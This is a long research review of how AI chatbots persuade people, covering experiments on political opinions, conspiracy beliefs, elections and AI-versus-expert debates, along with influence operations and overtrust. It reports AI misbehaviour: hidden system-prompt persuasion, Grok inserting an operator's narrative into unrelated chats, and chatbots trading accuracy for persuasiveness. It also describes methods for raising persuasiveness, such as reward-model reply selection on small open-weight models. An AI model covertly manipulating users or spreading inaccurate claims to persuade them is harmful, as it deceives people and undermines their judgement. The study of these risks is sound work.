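# AI-enabled persuasion, influence operations and overtrust in automated systems

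## Persuasion, covert influence and trust in machines: the basic ideas

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, openly or covertly, truthfully or not. Until a few years ago, persuading someone in conversation required a person, but computer programs can now hold such conversations. They can also write propaganda in bulk and answer questions, and many people accept their answers without looking further.

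A hypothetical voter in Florida uses an AI assistant on her phone, mostly to plan trips and sort out bills. She asks it whether automation is likely to cost her brother his job. The assistant gives a sensible answer with many sources, and mentions in passing that a universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the government to everyone) would make job losses easier to bear. She has always opposed the idea, and doesn't know that somebody has told the assistant to argue against whatever view of basic income she already holds.

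Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, set up almost exactly this situation. They built an assistant, recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, let them get used to it for four weeks, and then gave one group a version with the hidden instruction for another eight. The participants knew they were in a study. A cruder case occurred outside any study in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

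A large language model (or model) is a program trained on text that produces text in reply to text, and a chatbot is a product built on one. The operator is whoever decides how the system behaves towards its users, which may be its developer, a company deploying it, a state or a campaign. An operator's easiest tool is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the chatbot receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. The hidden instruction in the experiment was of this kind. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from general text, changes the model itself and leaves no hidden text that could leak. Anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set by training) of an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it without the developer's supervision, so the operator may be someone the developer has never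 heard of.

Suppose instead that the assistant is honest, but a marketing firm uses a model to write posts for a hundred invented neighbours who all dislike basic income. This is an influence operation, an organised effort to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or how it is coordinated. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, gives much the same example, with a hundred fake citizens pushing one political view over a week. The voter never talks to the model, which only writes the posts that people or simple scripts then spread.

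An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of actions with little human direction, could also take over distributing content. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) distinguish "swarms" of agents that coordinate and adapt among themselves from AI-assisted writing and from centrally managed networks of fake personas. As of October 2026, they saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running operations at scale.

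Organised deception of this sort is older than language models, but it used to need paid staff. Swed and Giemza, in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns*, trace the mass-production approach to 2014, when Russia flooded Ukraine with disinformation. For the 2016 US election, hundreds of workers at a "troll farm" in St Petersburg ran fake accounts and bots, which are accounts that post automatically. The labour was expensive, and according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), the accounts' repetitive patterns helped researchers and platforms catch them. Political campaigns also had targeted advertising, which matches messages to what an advertiser knows about each voter. Velez and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that both campaign advertisements and such targeting had small effects. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*,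 expects models to work instead through large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding text, with little need for psychological profiles. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can make foreign campaigns larger and better, but leaves open whether they influence public opinion.

The voter can also be misled without fake neighbours or a hidden instruction, when nobody is trying to persuade her. She asks the assistant what a basic income would cost, it gives a wrong figure, and she repeats it at dinner. This is overtrust, which is trust in a system greater than its reliability warrants. One common measure of it is the over-reliance rate, the share of a system's wrong outputs that a user accepts.

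These problems can occur together. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods, as Jessica Brandt recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The campaign's claims gained credibility because people habitually believe these tools. Separating the problems is still useful, because evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. For example, an experiment in which chatbots argue well does not show whether anyone reads posts from a hundred fake accounts posing as neighbours.

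### Where persuasion turns into manipulation

Most persuasion is harmless, and much of it is useful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers people relevant facts and sound reasons and lets them weigh these for themselves. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

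On this view, manipulation wrongs its target even when it fails, so Akbulut and colleagues count "process harm" separately from "outcome harm". Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is narrower, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy last revised in 2026, sorts the main proposals into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and describes problem cases for each. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that the bypassing test is both too narrow and too broad. It misses cases where charm or peer pressure manipulates people whose reasoning is working normally. It also counts ordinary testimony as manipulation, because believing what somebody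 tells you involves no conscious reasoning, though hardly anyone would call that manipulative.

Two cases put the working definition under strain, and chatbots make both of them common.

A chatbot can favour one side while stating only true facts. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested this in *JANUS* by giving a model three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision and asking for a summary. They then repeated the request with the same facts and an institutional goal, such as raising enrolment or encouraging investment. Across 160 scenarios and 12 model configurations, the goal rarely made a model leave facts out. Instead, models moved the favourable facts towards the front and slanted the wording, so that a cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". On scores that run from −1 to 1, framing shifted by 0.15 to 0.30 in the goal's favour, while the choice of facts never shifted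 by more than about 0.03.

Every summary has to put something first, and a surgeon must mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate before the other. But unavoidable influence does not excuse deliberate manipulation. In the Stanford entry's example, passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, but a man still does wrong if he uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the closing door. The harder problem is proving that a summary is biased. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, compare a speech that "was received well" but included controversial claims with one that included controversial claims but "was received well". Either sentence is defensible, so a bias shows only when someone asks the same model many matching questions about opposite political sides and compares the answers.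 In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), which examined how humans and models talk people into wrong answers, judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic they labelled.

The best way to judge a slanted selection of true facts is to ask what the listener thinks she is getting. A jury knows that a lawyer picks her facts, and it waits to hear the other side. But people often take chatbots for neutral authorities, as Phan and colleagues observe. A slanted selection that passes for a balanced summary is manipulation, because it leaves the listener with a false belief about where the evidence points, even though every sentence in it is true. The same selection is ordinary persuasion if the chatbot discloses that it is a campaign's advocate.

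The other hard case is a chatbot that argues fairly but whose instructor is hidden. Concealment is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, though an influential account by the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treats it as the essence of manipulation and would seem to count this chatbot as manipulative. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are visible. An anonymous pamphlet conceals its source but can still contain a good argument, which readers can check without knowing who paid for it.

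Concealing who is behind a message bypasses a person's judgement only if the concealment helps persuade her. If the voter would have dismissed the remark about basic income on learning that someone had ordered it, then the secrecy helped change her mind. If the argument would have persuaded her anyway, the operator was less than candid but did not bypass her judgement. Researchers can't make this comparison for a single person, but they can make it across groups. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which a chatbot argued for a pro-immigration policy and told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. The two versions were equally persuasive. This suggests that hiding the use of AI matters little, though hiding who paid for a message might matter more because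 it conceals a motive.

Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defends the distinction in theory but concedes that it is hard to sustain in practice. Experimenters face the same difficulty because they cannot tell from a change in a participant's opinion whether reasons or tricks caused it, so Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

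### How researchers measure a change of mind

The obvious way to measure persuasion is to ask people what they think, let them talk to the chatbot, and ask again. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a scale from 0 to 100 and a conversation of at least five exchanges. Before-and-after ratings are not enough on their own, because people's answers may change just from thinking about the subject for ten minutes or from being asked the same question twice.

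Researchers therefore randomly assign participants either to the persuasive chatbot or to a control group that does something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a reliable difference between them afterwards must come from the treatment. The effect being measured depends on what the control group does. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a video on an unrelated topic, so their study measures the full effect of the persuasive conversation. In Google DeepMind's study, the control group read information cards that already leaned one way, so that study measures what a conversation adds to slanted reading. The two results are not directly comparable.

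Some evaluations ask raters how persuasive a text seems instead of measuring whether it changes people's opinions. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on these ratings in its risk assessment of an earlier model, o1, because perceived persuasiveness rarely matches real changes of opinion.

Studies report the size of a shift in two main units. A percentage point (pp) is one point on a percentage scale, so a rise in support from 40% to 45% is 5 pp. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers typically vary, and an effect in SDs is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the SD. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on their five-point scale. When they treated one of the questions as a yes-or-no ballot, the shift was 21 pp. The last figure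 looks much larger because it counts only people who switch to support, and a modest change in opinion can switch many people if they were already close to supporting the policy.

Measuring whether a shift in opinion lasts requires a follow-up survey. Chen and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five weeks, and 3,412 of the original 5,198 responded. On a yes-or-no measure, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition had risen by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation, and about 5 points of that remained, a little under 40% of the effect. On an average of three related questions, the effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 scale points, so nearly 60% remained.

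### From one conversation to a population

An effect on people who sat through a conversation is still a long way from an effect on a country. A simple product connects them:

Total influence = people reached × share who receive a persuasive message × average shift per message × share of the shift that lasts

The reasoning follows the political scientist John Zaller, who argued in 1992 that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots, and their estimates for three ways of reaching American voters fit the formula as follows.

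| Route | People reached | Share who receive the message | Immediate shift | Share that lasts | Lasting net votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, on the paid survey site Prolific | 110,000 | all | 13 pp | 5/13 | 5,500 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | 130 million | 0.9% | 13 pp | 5/13 | 57,000 |
| Unskippable video advertisement on YouTube | 42 million | all | 0.13 pp | 5/13 | 21,000 |

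The chatbot is equally persuasive in both of its rows, but the totals differ tenfold. On Prolific, the number of people available limits its total. On Meta, it can draw on half the adults in the country, but only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the trial advertisement sent the chatbot two or more messages. The video is a hundred times less persuasive per viewer, but its total is still well above the Prolific chatbot's because nearly everyone it reaches has to watch it.

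The YouTube row also shows how much an estimate can depend on one poorly known number. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would carry over to real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%. With the median answer, 14%, the estimate for the video rises to about 294,000 votes, five times the estimate for the Meta chatbot, which was not reduced in this way.

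A large value for one factor therefore doesn't show that the overall effect is large, because another factor can be close to zero. A headline about a very persuasive model concerns only the average shift, and one about a network of thousands of fake accounts concerns, at most, the number of people reached. Political conversations with chatbots, for example, are rare in everyday use.

The factors also affect one another. An operator who makes a chatbot argue harder may raise the average shift in opinion but lose users who notice. People who bring up politics unprompted are likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change, so a shift measured on paid volunteers may not carry over to them. Some published results also combine two factors. An "intent-to-treat" effect is averaged over everyone assigned to a persuasive chatbot, including those who never saw the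 message, so it already accounts for the share who received it. Multiplying the effect by that share would count it twice.

The product measures only changes of opinion, but propagandists sometimes have other aims. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents research from Clemson University on Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The Clemson researchers tracked the stories through social media and into Google searches, because Russian operations now try mainly to change what people talk about. Such a campaign can succeed even if the average shift in belief is close to zero.

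## What makes a chatbot persuasive

An operator can do little to make people want to talk politics with a chatbot, but has many ways to change how the chatbot argues. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compares the main ones. The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific and had them discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They instructed the model to persuade each participant of a particular position, one of 707 used in the study.

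Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, chatted for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, or 42,357 different people, since many joined more than one.

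Chatbots are more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points on the scale, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more.

### Size and training

Larger models persuade better, but the gain is modest. To isolate the effect of scale, measured by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open-weight models the same basic training in conversation. Each tenfold increase in scale added 1.8 points among these models and 1.6 points across all the models in the study.

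Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, scale made no reliable difference to persuasiveness. The best persuader was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 11.8 points. It beat GPT-4.5, which the researchers believe is considerably larger, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which they believe is the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, slightly more than the 3.2-point gain the study's trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in scale.

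Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between the two versions, so the researchers can attribute the gap to post-training but not to any particular part of it. A routine update could evidently make an operator's chatbot much more persuasive even if the operator did not ask for that.

### How a reward model picks a reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their simpler method was to train a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that it would imitate them. This produced no reliable gain. What worked was a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's draft replies before the participant sees any of them:

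1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's ratings before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from the exchange so far, how far the person's opinion would move.
3. In a new conversation, the chatbot drafts at least 12 possible replies at every turn.
4. The reward model scores each draft, and the chatbot sends the one with the highest score. The process starts again when the participant answers.

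Suppose a voter objects that a basic income would make people lazy. One draft reply from the chatbot might concede the point and change the subject, while another might cite employment figures from a pilot scheme. The reward model scores each reply on how much it is likely to change her mind, and no step checks whether the figures are right.

The method added 2.3 points to the open-weight models, which had started at 7.3. The most striking gain was in Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That is roughly the 51% gain that the study's abstract gives as the largest from post-training. Companies' own models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts are too similar for the reward model to have much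 to choose from.

A propagandist could therefore match a leading company's model from the previous year without using that company's product or facing its safeguards. The obstacle is collecting the data, which requires tens of thousands of persuasive conversations with people who report their opinions before and after.

### Instructions and personal data

Writing a system prompt takes much less work than collecting data. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. In the most basic one, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they asked it to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, to point out that similar people agreed, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing.

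The chatbot was most persuasive when prompted to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It then moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points it achieved with the basic prompt. Prompts to use moral appeals or deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. People may not credit a machine with much empathy, so these techniques may still work well for human campaigners.

Using personal data made the chatbot only slightly more persuasive. People have worried about political messages that exploit such data since at least 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claims that it had targeted voters this way. Hackenburg and colleagues tried giving the chatbot the participant's initial rating and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and giving the reward model the same details. These methods increased persuasion by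 0.4 points on average, and none increased it by more than 1.

Personal data is useful only if different people respond to different arguments, and these results suggest that most people respond to much the same ones. The study measured only the benefit of knowing something about the person in advance, because every chatbot could tailor its replies to what the participant typed.

| Change | Effect before the change (points) | Gain (points) |
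|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o) | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model, open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times the scale | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Reward model, companies' own models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

### Whether facts do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that most of these differences have a single explanation, information density, which they measured by counting the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. They found that whatever made a chatbot more persuasive usually also made it produce more claims. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion.

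Information density explains an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. A condition is a combination such as GPT-4.5 with the storytelling prompt and no personal data. The percentages therefore concern why some conditions persuade better than others, not why some participants are persuaded more than others in the same condition.

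This does not yet show that the claims cause the persuasion, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts but not claims. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of deploying one conversational system instead of another from the effect of a feature of the conversation, such as its civility. An experiment that randomises prompts measures the effect of the prompt. A prompt that asks for facts may also make replies longer, more specific or more confident, and any of these might explain the persuasion.

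In the study, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open-weight models. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. If that rate holds here, most of the improvement came from something other than the number of claims, perhaps a better choice of claims.

A more direct test is to remove the facts from the chatbot's arguments. The most careful studies of this kind had a benign purpose.

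### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The researchers gave each answer to GPT-4 Turbo and told it to persuade the person out of the belief. Confidence in the theory fell by about 20%, even though many psychologists had thought such beliefs serve emotional needs and resist evidence. After the researchers corrected their data in September 2026, the reduction among the 2,044 people in the main analyses was still about 20%.

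The method also works on beliefs deeply rooted in religious and ethnic identity. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried it on 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of these conversations at a time to find out why they work. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100. It fell about as much when the researchers told the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them, or presented the exchange to participants as a debate. But when they told the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The chatbot instead used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking believers in a 9/11 conspiracy to think of the victims.

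The number of facts mattered much less. In another version, the chatbot kept its replies short, which cut claims per conversation from 26 to 18. At the rate found in the British political experiments, this should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. But the short version was slightly more persuasive than the standard one, and the margin of uncertainty allows for a loss of at most about 1.5 points. Conspiracy beliefs may respond differently from political opinions, but the result is evidence against the idea that every additional claim helps.

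A long exchange was not essential either. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a single message written for the individual had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. In the British experiments, written messages on politics had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Costello and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's main advantage is having the right counterevidence ready for whichever theory somebody names, and suggest that a person with the same evidence might do as well.

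### Elections

Facts also seem to matter when people choose between candidates, though many have firm loyalties. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them.

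In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard a lot about both candidates. Earlier research found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. All these shifts are larger than video advertisements typically produce. When researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the chatbots' effect fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

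### Newer models complicate the picture

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, object that a model forbidden to use facts may argue worse in every respect. Their own experiments encouraged models to use facts. They gave newer models the information prompt from the British study and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade.

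In a November 2025 experiment, 6,157 people on Prolific talked with chatbots about either a $15 federal minimum wage or in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The chatbots argued against each participant's view. The table shows how many percentage points the chatbots added to the share of participants who agreed with them, averaged across both issues.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Both prompts |
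|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

The instruction to use facts helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Claude ranks first overall only because the last column averages the results from the two prompts. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude with the plain prompt, although the estimates are too imprecise to rank the top models. Claude's lead over Grok is more certain, and Claude also led Grok in an August 2025 experiment with 12,988 participants and slightly older models.

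The August experiment also compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots had far more time to persuade people, typically writing about 600 words. Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in which a model declined to take a side.

They then had GPT-5.2 rate the November conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relation to how much participants' opinions shifted. Calls to action, such as suggesting that a participant sign a petition, had the strongest relation, and rebutting the participant was associated with smaller shifts. These are only correlations. A chatbot may suggest a petition because the participant already agrees, and may keep rebutting those who resist. Still, the results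 suggest that an opinion scale may miss part of what chatbots can do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI can affect what people do as well as what they think.

Newer models may also need less encouragement to use facts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a more recent chatbot given one of the British study's prompts made 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the British study. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the difference, though the two studies were not a controlled comparison. If a model already supplies all the evidence that helps, asking it for more could crowd out whatever else makes it convincing.

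The evidence supports a narrower version of the original explanation. In both the conspiracy and election experiments, chatbots were much less persuasive without relevant evidence. The number of claims is a poorer guide to persuasiveness, because reducing it had no detectable negative effect in one study, and prompting GPT-5 to make more claims backfired in another.

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 claims that the chatbots made in the British experiments and rated 81% of them more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

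But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. The reward model lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by only 2 points, while training on successful conversations made them almost 5 points more accurate but no more persuasive.

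The researchers also estimated what an operator could achieve by combining the best model, prompt and training. Such a chatbot would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with it. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate.

In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), see a risk that AI persuasion will exploit imbalances in what models "know". An operator could then spread more falsehoods for one side than the other without intending to.

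These patterns might mean that false claims are especially persuasive, or only that a chatbot gets more facts wrong when it tries to include more of them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling a large Llama model to make things up. This did not make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims grew by only 2.5 percentage points. They found better evidence by comparing all the conditions in the study. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive.

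False claims therefore look like a by-product, at least on ordinary political issues. They also don't seem to make the persuader much less persuasive. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. This may be because people don't notice which claims are false, but the data cannot show the reason.

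Falsehoods matter more to a chatbot's persuasiveness when the conclusion it argues for is false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that GPT-4o could strengthen conspiracy beliefs as well as weaken them, and that instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to strengthen them. A chatbot can find true facts to support either side of an argument about the minimum wage, but very few to support the claim that the moon landing was faked.

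In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford regards this body of research as good news for human rationality, because people change their minds in response to evidence and argument. The conspiracy experiments support that view, but the political ones support it less well. Responding to evidence reliably leads people to the truth only if the evidence is reliable, and somebody who hears 25 claims in nine minutes has no time to check them.

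### How long the effects last

Most of the political effect fades within weeks, but some remains. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36% of the original shift remained in one group of conversations and 42% in another. In the US election experiment, according to PsyPost, about a third of the shift remained when the researchers contacted voters again. These figures are close to the share that remained after five weeks in the earlier immigration experiment, on its yes-or-no measure.

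The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted better and had not changed substantially two months later. This may be because people regularly hear messages that oppose their political opinions, whereas a believer who learns the ordinary explanation for a supposed clue may rarely hear anyone dispute it. No experiment has tested this possibility directly. Repeating political arguments does not necessarily make up for their fading effects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the covert arguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations.

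## Whether AI persuades better than skilled people

A chatbot that moves opinion by ten points is remarkable only if a person in the same chat would have moved it less. Until recently, AI and people were close in persuasiveness. In 2019, IBM's Project Debater lost a live debate on preschool subsidies to Harish Natarajan, a former world championship finalist. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 was reliably more persuasive than ordinary people in short online debates, but only when it had personal details about its opponent. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found models and people about equally persuasive on average.

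Experienced debaters also did about as well as an AI model. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) set the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 of them in 100 debates and had raters judge transcripts that did not identify the speakers. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors. Raters generally scored it above the humans for clarity and confidence, but no higher for evidence or convincingness.

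Newer models persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. The main evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

### The contest

The first three experiments, which began in October 2025, covered ten positions on UK policy. As in the earlier British experiments, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The website randomly matched each participant with an AI or a person who was logged in and waiting, without indicating which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

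The AIs were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were told to supply facts, the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British experiments. The 295 human persuaders included members of the public, people who had won through a four-round online persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised with real participants for about an hour and a half, and could win £1,000 bonuses.

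The AI was more persuasive than every group, including the professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who took part in the third experiment. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners.

| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points) |
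|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion by 13.9 points on average compared with the control group. No individual human matched that, and human persuaders within the same group differed little from one another. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

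In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported using methods such as stories, shared values and careful listening more than facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points.

In the second experiment, a coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

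The AI's lead shrank with time because nearly all of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the issues again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This left the AI 1.5 points ahead.

### Speed and length

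In the most informative part of the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to a debater's pace, with delays averaging about 92 seconds and a target of 51 words per message. They did this because an elite debater typically took 95 seconds to send a 54-word reply, while the unrestricted AI sent 294 words in under a second. Over six turns, that comes to about 320 words from the debater and 1,760 from the AI.

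Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

New target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 after a quarter of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.25 × 60) / 0.75, or 48 words. Averaging 48 words over the remaining conversations would bring its final average to 51.

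At this pace, the gap between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, and both were about four points behind the unrestricted AI.

The researchers explain this by throughput, the amount of material a persuader can deliver in the time available. The slower AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and sense of being understood fell by only about half as much, which suggests that slowing the AI mainly reduced the information it conveyed rather than its charm.

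The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments. Once the researchers adjusted for it, they could no longer detect a difference between the AI and the humans.

The evidence that throughput as a whole affects persuasion is stronger than the evidence that the number of claims does. The researchers limited the AI's speed and message length, which reduced the number of claims it made. But shorter messages also leave less room to explain a point, and a slow partner may hold people's attention less well. Because they changed speed and length together, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

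The result also seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where cutting claims from 26 to 18 did not detectably reduce persuasion. Diminishing returns could reconcile them. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, and the drop from 37 claims to 12 explains the slower AI's entire loss of 4.2 points, then a drop from 26 to 18 should reduce persuasion by about 1.4 points. That is just within the conspiracy study's margin of uncertainty, so the two findings are compatible. Differences between politics and conspiracy theories may also matter.

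In these conversations, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. If listeners do not notice careless errors, those errors do little harm to a persuader who succeeds by making many claims.

### Which contest is fair

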